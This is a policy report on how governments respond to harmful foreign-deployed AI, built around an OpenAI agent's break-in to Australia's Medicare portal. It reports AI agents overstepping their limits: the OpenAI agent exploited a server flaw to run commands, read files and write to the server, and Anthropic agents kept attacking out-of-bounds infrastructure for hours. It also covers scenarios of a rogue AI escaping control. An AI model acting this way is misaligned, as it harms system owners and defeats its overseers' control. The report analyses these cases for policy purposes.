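# How governments decide whether to act against dangerous AI systems deployed from abroad

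## What is the choice between intervening and standing aside?

In September 2026, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an AI agent of the American company OpenAI had broken into a government data portal in June, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). His government could complain to the company, try to prosecute it, cut off its services in Australia or let the matter rest. Other governments face a similar decision whenever an AI system deployed from abroad does harm on their territory or threatens to. A government can lose support among its voters and trust among its allies whether it acts or stands aside.

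In this report, an AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as using websites or running programs. Deployment means making an AI system available to users or letting it act on real systems, including by accident during a test. (Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) explains that the agent in the Australian case was an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models.) Intervention is any government act meant to stop, limit or punish a foreign deployment, from a formal complaint to armed force. Inaction is leaving the deployment unopposed, either by decision or through delay.

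### Five kinds of foreign deployment

A government's useful options depend first on whether anyone can stop the system and, if so, whether that person wants to.

A hostile state may use AI as a weapon, for instance to break into an electricity company's network. The officials who could call off the attack want it to happen, so asking them to stop will work only if the victim has leverage over them. If they are using a commercial model or rented computers in a third country, the victim can instead ask the owners to cut off the attackers' access.

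Criminals who use a foreign model will not stop on request either, but the government of the country they work from did not order the crime and may be willing to help. Its police can arrest them, and the company that runs the model can close their accounts. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) lists criminals and terrorists alongside autocrats as people who might use AI for cyberattacks or to create new pathogens. But there may be little time to find the right police force. Australian official guidance, *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, describes how attackers can combine several minor weaknesses into a severe one and move quickly from the first break-in to data theft, extortion or disruption.

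When a foreign company's product causes harm, the government at least knows whom to contact. In January 2026 people were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children and share them on his social network X. Nolan (2026), in *U.K. investigation into X over allegedly illegal deepfakes*, cites an analysis that estimated the output at about 6,700 sexually explicit or "undressing" images an hour. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asked X and xAI what they were doing to comply with British law, according to its *Statement in response to Grok AI on X* (2026). If a company refuses, a government can turn to the internet providers that carry its service, or to the government of the country where the company is based.

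Agents that act against their developer's wishes are a newer problem. OpenAI said of the Australian incident that its models "took actions we did not intend", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The developer is the obvious party to ask for help and will usually want to give it, but it first has to notice what its agents are doing. Even then the harm may continue. Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* describes agents of Anthropic, another American developer, that kept attacking outside infrastructure for hours after the company's logs showed that the target was out of bounds.

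The last kind is the open-weight release, in which a developer publishes a model's internal parameters, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can copy and run it. A government can ask the developer to hold the model back before publication. Afterwards nobody can recall it, and the government can only approach the websites that host copies and the people who run them, one at a time. The Australian government plans compulsory assessments of open models, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Even after publication, a government can use an assessment to warn users.

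A real case can belong to more than one of these kinds. A hostile state may run an open-weight model that a company in a friendly country published in good faith, and the company can then do nothing about it.

### How AI differs from missiles and reactors

Governments learned to deal with dangerous foreign technology mostly from weapons and nuclear plants, and some of those habits do not suit AI. A missile normally belongs to a government and stays where it is until somebody orders a launch. A reactor takes years to build and cannot move. An AI model is a set of files that anyone holding them can easily copy, so destroying one copy may achieve nothing. This problem applies in full to open-weight and stolen models, but a company that keeps its model on its own servers can switch it off. The data centres where companies train the largest models are also about as fixed and visible as reactors.

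Private companies own most of the leading AI systems. These companies can now operate tools that once required the budget and structure of a national military, as the Lowy Institute commentary points out. In a crisis, a foreign ministry may therefore have to deal with a firm whose home government may not have ordered or known about the firm's actions.

Speed is another difference. A company can offer a new model to users in dozens of countries on the day of its release, and an agent can do damage before anyone at the developer has looked at the logs. Australia had weeks to investigate, but leaders might have only minutes in a more acute crisis.

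Threats of retaliation work on people who are deciding whether to do harm, but when an agent breaks into a server that its developer never meant it to touch, nobody has decided to do harm. Punishment can still make developers more careful, which is a reason for fines and criminal liability, but a much weaker reason for treating the break-in as a hostile act by the country where the developer is based.

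### The range between the two ends

Few governments choose between doing nothing and using force. Britain's response to Grok went up by steps. The data protection regulator made its enquiry in the first week of January 2026, and on 12 January Ofcom, the regulator for online safety, opened a formal investigation of X. As Nolan sets out, that investigation could end in a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of the company's global revenue, whichever is greater, and in severe cases a court could order British internet providers to block the site. Malaysia and Indonesia had already gone to blocking. (Nolan writes that they blocked X, while Washington Examiner's *US issues stark warning to UK over potential ban of Musk's X* has them blocking Grok.)

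Steps beyond fines and blocks are more dangerous. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that international law permits, within limits, in response to another state's unlawful act. Disrupting the computers from which that state is attacking might be one. A preventive attack, which is among the most dangerous steps, is meant to stop a danger that may arise later rather than one that is imminent. Bombing a data centre because of what its owners might train there would be an example.

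The line between weak intervention and standing aside is also unclear. A government that has sent a letter and is waiting for a reply has intervened, but barely. Another government may stand aside without deciding to, because no one with the power to act has heard about the incident.

### Four political costs

Voters and allies can each resent either choice, so a government risks losing votes at home and the trust of its allies whether it intervenes or stands aside. People often describe the choice as a dilemma between only two of these four risks, losing votes by intervening and losing allies' trust by standing aside.

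| | If the government acts | If it does not act |
|---|---|---|
| **At home** | Free-speech campaigners attack Britain's investigation of X. | Australian AI experts call for the prosecution of OpenAI. |
| **Among allies** | An American official threatens Britain with reprisals if it bans X. | A state asks an ally to help block a foreign system that is attacking its hospitals; the ally declines, and the state trusts it less (a hypothetical case). |

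The familiar dilemma includes only two risks, losing support at home by acting and straining alliances by not acting. It fits a danger from a rival, where voters fear a fight and allies want help. When the system belongs to a company in an allied country, that ally may instead press for restraint.

Britain faced threats of US retaliation over a possible ban on X. Sarah Rogers, an under-secretary at the US State Department, said that "nothing is off the table" if Britain banned the platform, and the Washington Examiner relays a report that the department was considering barring British officials from traveling to the United States. In December 2025 the Trump administration had already barred five Europeans from the country for allegedly pressing technology firms to censor American opinions. Kraus recounts that in February 2025 President Trump had also issued an order describing plans for tariffs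 against foreign measures that harm American companies or discriminate against them. The two governments agreed about the images but disagreed about the remedy. By a British minister's account of their meeting, Vice President JD Vance had called the images "entirely unacceptable".

Britain also faced criticism at home for acting, and its ministers kept some distance from the decision by saying it was a matter for Ofcom. Nick Anstead of the London School of Economics told Nolan that this had already taken the question slightly out of politics.

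In Australia, domestic pressure favoured action. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that several AI experts had called for OpenAI's prosecution before the government announced plans for a regulator in November 2026. Strategic Analysis' *Australia's AI complacency* had already faulted a speech by the prime minister for not addressing the damage AI was doing to the country's digital security. The familiar dilemma was therefore roughly reversed, since voters were a possible reason to act and the alliance with Washington was a possible reason for caution.

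None of this evidence measures the actual costs, because experts and campaigners may not share voters' views and threatened reprisals may not happen. Any of the four costs can also turn out to be a gain, since voters may reward a government for standing up to a foreign company and allies may be grateful for help.

### Names for the costs

Political scientists have terms for some of these costs, and the terms are narrower than the cells of the table.

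An audience cost is the support a leader loses at home for making a threat or promise and not carrying it out. The idea owes much to Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), which models a crisis as a contest in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. In the model, a leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which is larger the longer the public confrontation has lasted. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) explains that voters punish leaders for not doing what they said they would. When Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, told his party's MPs "If X cannot control Grok, we will", he risked an audience cost if he then did nothing. A leader who had promised nothing would not incur one, though voters might still blame him for failing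 to protect them.

A belligerence cost is the support that a leader loses at home for having threatened or used force at all. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated it from the punishment for inconsistency. A president who threatens a cyberattack on a foreign data centre and then carries it out has kept her word, so she incurs no audience cost, but she may lose the voters who never wanted the threat. Blocking a website is not force, so the complaints of Britain's free-speech campaigners are at most a related kind of cost.

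Abandonment is an ally's failure to give help that its partner counted on, and entrapment is being drawn by an ally into an unwanted conflict. Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* argues that reducing the fear of one tends to increase the fear of the other. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* uses entrapment more narrowly, for cases in which a state fights for a partner that took risks because the state's commitment had emboldened it. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) argue in a study of South Korea that a weaker ally can have both fears at once. If its powerful partner sabotages a foreign AI laboratory, the weaker ally may suffer the retaliation, and the partner may then not come to its aid.

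Credibility is the degree to which others believe that a state will do what it has said. In Fearon's model, an adversary learns more from a threat when voters would punish the leader who made it for backing down. Allies judge credibility too, and they may take a government's conduct in one dispute as evidence of how it will act in the next.

Attribution means establishing who caused an incident and whether they intended it. Investigators can establish one without the other. They may trace an intrusion to a company's servers, for example, and still not know whether an employee, a customer, a thief or the agent itself started it. Australia learned who was responsible because OpenAI told it. Without such a disclosure, a government may not know which of the five kinds of deployment it faces, and the same break-in could call for a warning to a hostile government or a phone call to a company in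 a friendly country.

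## What can a government do about a foreign AI system?

A government that knows who runs a harmful system will usually start by talking to them. If that fails, it can warn the public, ban the system from its own offices, block it, fine or prosecute those responsible, impose sanctions or export controls, hack the computers involved, or use armed force. These measures are listed roughly from mild to severe, but governments often take several at once.

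### From a complaint to a prosecution

A private complaint can end the harm within hours if the developer runs the system on its own servers and is willing to switch it off. The government needs nobody's permission to complain and can drop the matter at any time. But a complaint has no effect on a developer who disagrees, and ministers may struggle to explain why they said nothing publicly if voters hear of the incident later.

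A public warning helps the people at risk protect themselves. Within a day, a cybersecurity agency can tell hospitals to stop using a model, or to fix a weakness an AI agent is exploiting, without needing anyone else's consent. The agency can withdraw a mistaken warning, though the product's customers may not come back. A detailed warning can also show other attackers where the weakness is.

A government that bans a foreign model from its own offices is acting as a customer. Ministers can order the ban in days and cancel it as easily, but carrying it out takes longer because departments have to find every product that contains the model. The ban protects official data but not households or businesses.

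A government can have a website blocked across the whole country without the consent of the foreign company or its home government. Internet providers can cut off the site within hours or days of an order and restore it just as quickly, but getting the order may take months where, as in Britain, a regulator has to investigate and a court has to approve it. Determined users can get round a block by routing their traffic through another country, while people who used the service harmlessly may lose it. Blocking a website also does little about an agent that is breaking into computers from outside, since the agent can come in from a different address.

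Fines and prosecutions take months or years, so they rarely stop harm that is already under way, but they give companies a reason to be careful in future. A government can collect a fine most easily from a company with money or customers in the country. To try a person who lives abroad, it normally needs that country to extradite them. Many computer crimes also require intent, which prosecutors may be unable to prove if the developer never wanted its agent to break in. Time served in prison, unlike a fine, cannot be returned after a successful appeal.

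### Sanctions, hacking and force

Sanctions forbid dealings with named people, companies or governments, and export controls stop the sale of particular goods, such as the chips that run AI models. A government can impose both under its own law. Banks can freeze accounts the day sanctions are imposed, but economic pressure may take years to change the target's policy. Export controls can slow the training of the next model and limit how many copies of the present one can run, but chips already delivered keep working. Other countries that sell the same goods must join in, or the target will buy from them. A government can lift the controls quickly, but by then the target may have built up its own suppliers.

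In a cyber disruption, government hackers break into the computers running the harmful system and disable them. This can take minutes if they already have a way in, but may take months if they don't. They can reverse the disruption if they only take a server offline, but may not be able to if they wipe it. The server may belong to an innocent company in a third country, and the government planning the disruption ought to ask that country's government first. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations and mostly served tactical purposes, though he expects AI to change some of the reasons for this. Judging by that record, a disruption is more likely to interrupt an attack than to make a hostile government give up.

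Armed force can destroy a data centre or its power supply within hours once aircraft or missiles are in position. It is the least reversible response, because it may kill people and start a war. An attacker may need access to allies' bases or airspace, and it needs a legal justification that few AI incidents would provide. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a future in which countries hold back one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage. Such threats are meant to prevent dangerous development and are of little use once a model is in circulation.

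The table sets each response against the five kinds of deployment.

| Response | Hostile state using AI as a weapon | Criminals using a foreign model | Company's harmful product | Agent acting against its developer's wishes | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private complaint | Attackers ignore it; firms whose services they use may help | The model's operator can close accounts | Works if the company agrees | Usually the best first step | Useful before publication only |
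| Public warning | Helps targets defend themselves | Helps likely victims take precautions | Steers users away | Helps other victims check their systems | Still useful after publication |
| Ban on government use | Little effect on an attack from outside | Little effect | Protects official data | Little effect on an agent from outside | Protects official systems |
| Blocking the service | Attackers change addresses | Criminals abroad keep their access | Cuts off most users at home | The agent may find another route | Little effect on copies already downloaded |
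| Fines and prosecution | Officials abroad stay out of reach | Works if the country they live in helps | Strong if the company does business locally | Encourages care; intent is hard to prove | Reaches some users, but cannot recall copies |
| Sanctions and export controls | Slow pressure | Can freeze money once police have names | Strong, but may anger an ally | Usually excessive | Can limit chips, but cannot recall copies |
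| Cyber disruption | Can interrupt an attack | Can disable servers, ideally with local consent | Hard to justify when blocking is available | A last resort if the developer cannot stop it | Removes one copy at a time |
| Armed force | Conceivable after an armed attack | Rarely lawful or useful | Unlawful and excessive | Unlawful in almost any likely case | Cannot reach every copy |

Less severe measures are sometimes more effective than severe ones. Calling the developer of a runaway agent, for example, may work better than a missile strike, because the developer can shut the agent down. Open-weight models are the hardest case, and almost all effective measures against them must be taken before the weights are published. Barnett and Scher expect the open release of highly capable models to drastically increase the danger from malicious users, for instance by helping them develop biological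 weapons.

### What international law allows

A government may always take unfriendly but lawful measures, which international lawyers call retorsion. It needs a legal justification only for acts that break a treaty or another international rule. The main text on these justifications is the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by a United Nations body of legal experts. International courts often rely on the articles, although they are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly has commended them in the five resolutions listed in *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001).

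In its commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) gives embargoes, limits on diplomatic contact and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as examples of unfriendly acts. Complaints, warnings and bans on government use will normally also be lawful. A block or an embargo may be unlawful if the government has promised in a trade agreement to let the other country's companies into its market. The government then needs an exception in the agreement or one of the general justifications.

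Countermeasures are one such justification. Under the articles, an injured state may suspend an obligation it owes to another state if conduct attributable to that other state has already breached an obligation towards it. The injured state must first ask the other to stop and repair the damage, give notice of what it plans to do, and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights without notice. Its response must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. It may not use or threaten force or violate fundamental human rights, and it must stop once the other state has complied.

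Countermeasures are meant to get a state to meet its obligations, and the International Law Commission states explicitly that they are not a punishment. A government that takes them after misjudging who was responsible may itself have broken the law. Countermeasures also do not excuse a government from its obligations to a third country, such as the one where an attacker has rented servers.

International law does not settle whether an ally of the injured state may also take countermeasures. The International Law Commission called such cases controversial in 2001 and left the question open. An ally can still help by taking unfriendly but lawful measures. If it declines to go further, its reasons may be legal as well as political.

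States also have a duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to violate another state's rights. The International Court of Justice stated this duty in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. The court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. Governments disagree about how far the duty applies to computers. If it does apply, a private complaint has a legal use as well as a diplomatic one, because the home government can no longer say it did not know after receiving it.

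A state can plead necessity even if no one else has broken the law, which makes the plea attractive when an AI system causes harm by accident. Article 25 requires that the act be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent danger, and that it not seriously damage an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community. A state cannot rely on necessity if it helped to create the situation, or if the obligation itself excludes the plea. The excuse lasts only as long as the danger does, and the state may still owe compensation.

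The UN Charter bans states from using or threatening force against each other, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the necessary measures, and requires states to report any action they take at once. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. Many governments accept that a cyber operation could qualify if it caused death and destruction on the scale of a bombing, but stealing data would not. Some also claim a right to act against an attack that is about to happen, but attacking a laboratory because of what it may build in a few years goes well beyond that.

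### An example: an agent in a hospital network

Suppose an AI agent gets out of a company's test environment and into a hospital network in another country. It shuts down the laboratory system, and doctors have to postpone operations. The company's home government did not order the test or know about it.

The injured government can immediately complain to the company, warn other hospitals and stop buying the company's products. It can also investigate the company under its own criminal law. It can do all of this whether or not the home government has done anything wrong.

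A government can lawfully take countermeasures, such as suspending a treaty obligation, only against a state that is responsible for a wrongful act. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a private company's conduct counts as the state's if the company was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, if it was exercising governmental authority that the law had given it, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. None of these applies here. Being based in a country and paying taxes there does not make a company part of its government. If the injured government suspended a treaty obligation in response to the break-in alone, it would therefore be violating international law.

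The legal position could change within hours if the injured government passes on the servers' addresses and asks for help, and the home government does nothing even though it could easily order the company to shut them down. The injured government could then argue that the home state is knowingly letting its territory be used for harm. Under the articles, a failure to act can be a wrongful act, so the injured government could argue for countermeasures against the home state after making a formal demand. The countermeasures would have to respond to the failure to help, however, and other governments dispute how far the duty to help applies in cyberspace.

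The home government can defend the company in public without adopting the break-in, for example by calling a proposed fine unfair. If it said that the agent did the right thing and acted for the country, the state might be responsible for the break-in, to the extent that it really adopted the conduct as its own.

If nobody can reach the company and the agent is still operating, the injured government might disable the foreign servers for a few hours and plead necessity. Hospital care is plausibly an essential interest, and the danger is immediate. But the plea fails if the hospital could have ended the danger by disconnecting its network from the internet. It may also fail if the same servers were running emergency services in their own country, or if the injured government's own neglect had left the hospital exposed. The simplest solution is for the home government to consent, since an act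 within the limits of valid consent does not wrong the state that gave it.

Self-defence would not justify bombing the company's data centre. Postponed operations, though serious, are unlikely to amount to an armed attack. Even if patients died, the bombing would still not be justified, because the home state did not send the agent and force would hardly be necessary while the developer could turn the agent off.

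### If the system has spread around the world

These options mostly assume that someone can identify where the harmful system is running. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers what could be done if no one can. He imagines an AI that is outside human control, has spread or is about to spread worldwide, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. He examines three responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

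The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Nobody can know how well this would work without trying it. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and data centres may be among the better protected buildings. In a rough illustration, Vermeer calculates that it would take about 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse. The explosions could cripple the power grids that people would need to survive and fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for the start of a nuclear war.

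Shutting down the internet would be less violent but still very harmful, because banks, public safety services and much of industry depend on it. It would also be hard, because the internet has few central points of failure and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Interfering with the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses looks more practical, since American organisations run most of the root servers it depends on. But a capable AI might use the numerical addresses directly. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system, and people would then have to find and delete the remaining copies without the internet to coordinate their work.

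The remaining option is to release other AI tools, either to compete with the runaway system for computing power or to find and delete it. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options, although they are highly speculative. A tool independent enough to defeat the system might itself escape control. A more tightly limited tool might fail, unless its owners could compensate by giving it much more computing power than the runaway system has.

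Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not be effective in such a crisis, so governments should concentrate on preventing one and on agreeing plans beforehand. His conclusion covers only global measures taken by one country. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he says would probably be better where a government can identify specific targets. Cooperation is even more important for a country without American reach. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, recommends contingency plans, regular exercises with companies, and talks with other countries, including adversaries, about real-time incident response.

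### Should a government announce its response in advance?

A government can also try to deter harmful acts by announcing in advance how it will respond. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, propose that the United States deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging its AI systems by threatening responses such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. They consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, who put a national deterrence strategy among the ten most important priorities in AI security.

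The proposal has two parts. A detailed, largely secret internal policy would set out how American agencies should match their response to the severity of an attack. A short public statement, deliberately less specific, would warn adversaries that there will be consequences. This approach is more cautious than publishing a list of offences and penalties.

The argument for announcing a response in advance is that a threat cannot deter an adversary who has not heard it. Gekker and colleagues point out that Washington has not said what it would do if a foreign state stole a private company's model, so an adversary may think the risk acceptable. If the United States then retaliates, it risks escalation without having had a chance to prevent the theft. Working out the response early also gives officials time to choose a measured one, which is harder during a crisis.

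The main argument against publicly promising to respond is that it reduces flexibility. A rigid promise may commit a government to a response that is excessive or does not fit the case. Difficulties with attribution make this worse. Gekker and colleagues think that American agencies usually identify who carried out a major cyber operation, but find it harder to prove in public. A president might then have to choose between retaliating on evidence that allies cannot see and facing a political penalty for breaking the promise. The promise might also draw attention to the most valuable and vulnerable targets. Some threats are also ruled out, since openly threatening to bomb a data centre could itself violate the UN Charter.

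The two-part design addresses some of these objections, but the vaguer the public statement is, the more easily a government can back down quietly and the less an adversary or an ally can rely on the statement.

The proposal is about attacks on American AI, so it applies only partly to harm from AI deployed abroad. It fits a hostile state deciding whether to attack, but it fits a runaway agent badly because nobody chose the harm. For such cases, a government could announce whom a foreign developer must call, how quickly it must shut the agent down, and what penalty it faces for hiding the incident. These rules would target decisions that people at the company do make, and a government could enforce them without first proving that the harm was intended.

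## How have governments responded to foreign AI systems so far?

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Australia had no rule about whom a foreign developer must contact in such a case. OpenAI reported the break-in twelve weeks later, by email, to a mailbox that officials checked once a day. The government complained and then promised new laws. Several governments have kept Chinese models off official computers as a precaution. In the dispute over Grok, regulators acted against an American company while the harm was still going on, and the US government objected.

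### Australia and OpenAI: the break-in

Albanese explained in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) that OpenAI had set an internal model to research public spending on medicine. The agent first tried to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, and failed. It then turned to a website where researchers look up figures on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to a later OpenAI email quoted by Information Age, the agent found a way to make the site's server carry out instructions sent through the public page, without an account or password. It read parts of the site's internal files and settings, listed other files, and wrote a small test file to the server.

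The direct harm was small. The site held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the information the agent saw had since become public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or passwords, deleted anything, or created a way to regain access.

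Ministers and OpenAI differed slightly on the extent of the problem. OpenAI described activity involving several Australian government sites. Marles said that the agents' dealings with three other sites, including the statistics agency's, looked "entirely normal" and had reached only public information, Information Age reported at the time. The documents released in November describe a failed attempt to get non-public data from the statistics agency. A failed attempt is consistent with Marles's statement that the agents reached only public information, but "entirely normal" was a generous description of it.

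The table uses Australian time, so it lists the break-in on 19 June rather than 18 June, the date in most reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare statistics site. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident. |
| Early September | Marles meets OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. |
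| 11 September | Agency staff read the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the national cyber security centre. |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident. |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing. |
| 24 September | Albanese makes the incident public. |
| 10 November | The government accepts the 18 recommendations of its review. |
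| 23 November | The minister responsible for Services Australia releases almost 100 pages of emails and texts. |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It took nearly eight weeks to notice what its agent had done, and found out only because it was searching the records of billions of test and training runs after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It then took another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. During those four weeks, Marles made a trip to California, mentioned in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026), to discuss working with Altman and other technology leaders. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the break-in when they met.

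The Australian government was slow too. After OpenAI's email, nine days passed before the Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute heard of it. Agency staff sensibly spent several of those days checking that the weakness was real, but nobody senior could make a decision in the meantime, and an agent doing serious damage could have continued throughout. Even after the nine days, officials did not clearly understand what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them.

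### Why Albanese went public when he did

Albanese disclosed the break-in while he was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. Australia had just joined more than 20 other countries in a call, initiated by the leaders of Finland and Norway, for control over the most advanced models. A journalist asked whether he had timed the disclosure to strengthen that argument. He replied that the timing was "about ascertaining the facts".

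The chronology partly supports him, because the technical briefing took place only two days earlier. But in the released messages, government staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before Canberra was ready. Albanese may have wanted to establish the facts, avoid having OpenAI announce the breach first, and make his case at the United Nations, but saying which mattered most would be a guess. The opposition did not press the point. Its deputy leader, Jane Hume, was reluctant to comment on the timing, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026).

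### From a possible prosecution to a promise of new law

The government began by complaining and investigating. Albanese phoned Altman to express "extreme concern" about the incident and told him that the delay and the use of a public mailbox were unacceptable. Services Australia closed the site and moved its data to a better protected system. A taskforce led by the Prime Minister's department began an urgent review, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, helped with the forensic work. Albanese also asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police.

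Ministers' language about the law soon became more cautious. Albanese said at first that there would "obviously be legal consequences", while Marles said that the government was still working out whether OpenAI had broken any law. Government sources privately thought it unlikely, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which cites the Australian broadcaster ABC. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, was blunter in TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026): "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking." (His university has a sponsorship agreement with OpenAI.)

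No prosecution had followed by November. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an AI-assisted summary of other outlets' reports. If so, the police referral that Albanese had raised in September had not happened. The government's lawyers may have advised that there was no offence to report, or ministers may have preferred not to pursue a company they wanted to work with. When journalists asked Albanese on 10 November whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly, Information Age reported.

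In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian Parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was currently up to them, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Australian law already requires firms to disclose an intrusion into their systems within 72 hours, but a developer whose agent carried out the intrusion had no equivalent duty.

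The government's plan of 10 November is meant to close that gap. Companies developing the most advanced models would have to notify the government rapidly of incidents, let outsiders evaluate their models, manage serious risks, keep up security controls, publish safety frameworks and adapt as standards change. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties". According to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Piper Alderman, each of these duties matches a recommendation in a parliamentary committee's letter of 12 October. The government has not yet decided which companies the rules will cover, what "rapidly" means or how large the penalties will be.

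The review also recommended considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not need to prove intent. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, compared the problem to a gun, saying nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

Harsh penalties could discourage companies from disclosing incidents, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case. Australian agencies had not detected that intrusion themselves, and OpenAI could have kept quiet. The parliamentary committee therefore wanted to limit how authorities could use a company's own report against it. The government's announcement did not mention such protection, but the government accepted the review's separate recommendation to explore something similar. If the protection is too broad, a careless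 developer could escape punishment by reporting promptly.

These measures are all for the future, and none penalises OpenAI for what its agent did in June. HeadTopics reports that the company is not expected to face consequences. The legislation may be taking longer than ministers first suggested. In September an assistant minister spoke of introducing a bill by the end of 2026, but by November the plan was for 2027. The government has not published its full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

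### What the Australian case cost, as far as anyone can tell

The evidence on voters is indirect. Many Australians question AI companies' ethics and the environmental impact of their data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), which would make firm regulation popular. Henry Fraser, who studies technology law at Queensland University of Technology, told TimesLIVE that ministers either did not expect an American backlash or had decided that local politics favoured action anyway, though he was inferring their motives from outside government. The opposition coalition welcomed the new safeguards in November but wanted them to leave room for innovation, so the government had little reason to fear that its main rivals would attack it for acting.

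Doing nothing seems to have been politically riskier than complaining, but ministers also had reason not to go too far, because they want AI companies to invest in Australia. OpenAI is involved in building a very large data centre on the edge of Sydney. When the breach became public, OpenAI's and Anthropic's data centre projects were still waiting for government clearance. Experts told TimesLIVE that planning authorities might now give more weight to whether such companies benefit the community. The approval process therefore gives Australia some leverage over OpenAI without a new law, if it is willing to risk losing the investment.

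Relations with Washington were already tense. The Trump administration had objected to Australia's ban on social media for under-16s and to its levies on platforms that carry Australian news, and had called a plan for new user-safety duties "censorship". A law with large penalties for American AI developers could easily become another grievance. But the strain TimesLIVE describes comes mostly from these older disputes, and is not evidence that Washington punished Australia over the Medicare complaint or threatened to.

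The US government also appears to have had no part in the response. Albanese complained to Altman rather than to President Trump, the taskforce he announced consisted of Australian bodies, and his opening statement gave Washington no role. There was a case for involving the US, since the two governments had suffered similar intrusions. After the disclosure, it emerged that AI agents had also got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. But Trump had just used his own speech at the United Nations to attack calls to slow AI down. Dealing directly with the company let Albanese complain without first seeking US agreement.

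### Chinese models on government computers

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, attracted worldwide attention in January 2025 with a cheap and capable chatbot, and some governments reacted within weeks. Australia banned the app from government staff's devices, according to Mondaq's *Latest developments in AI, cyber security and digital platforms regulations* (2025). In the United States, the agency that runs military networks moved to block DeepSeek in January. The Commerce Department told staff in March not to use it on official devices, and Congress restricted it in intelligence systems in December, according to BOL News' *Trump Bans DeepSeek AI for US Federal Agencies*. The US Navy and several states also banned it.

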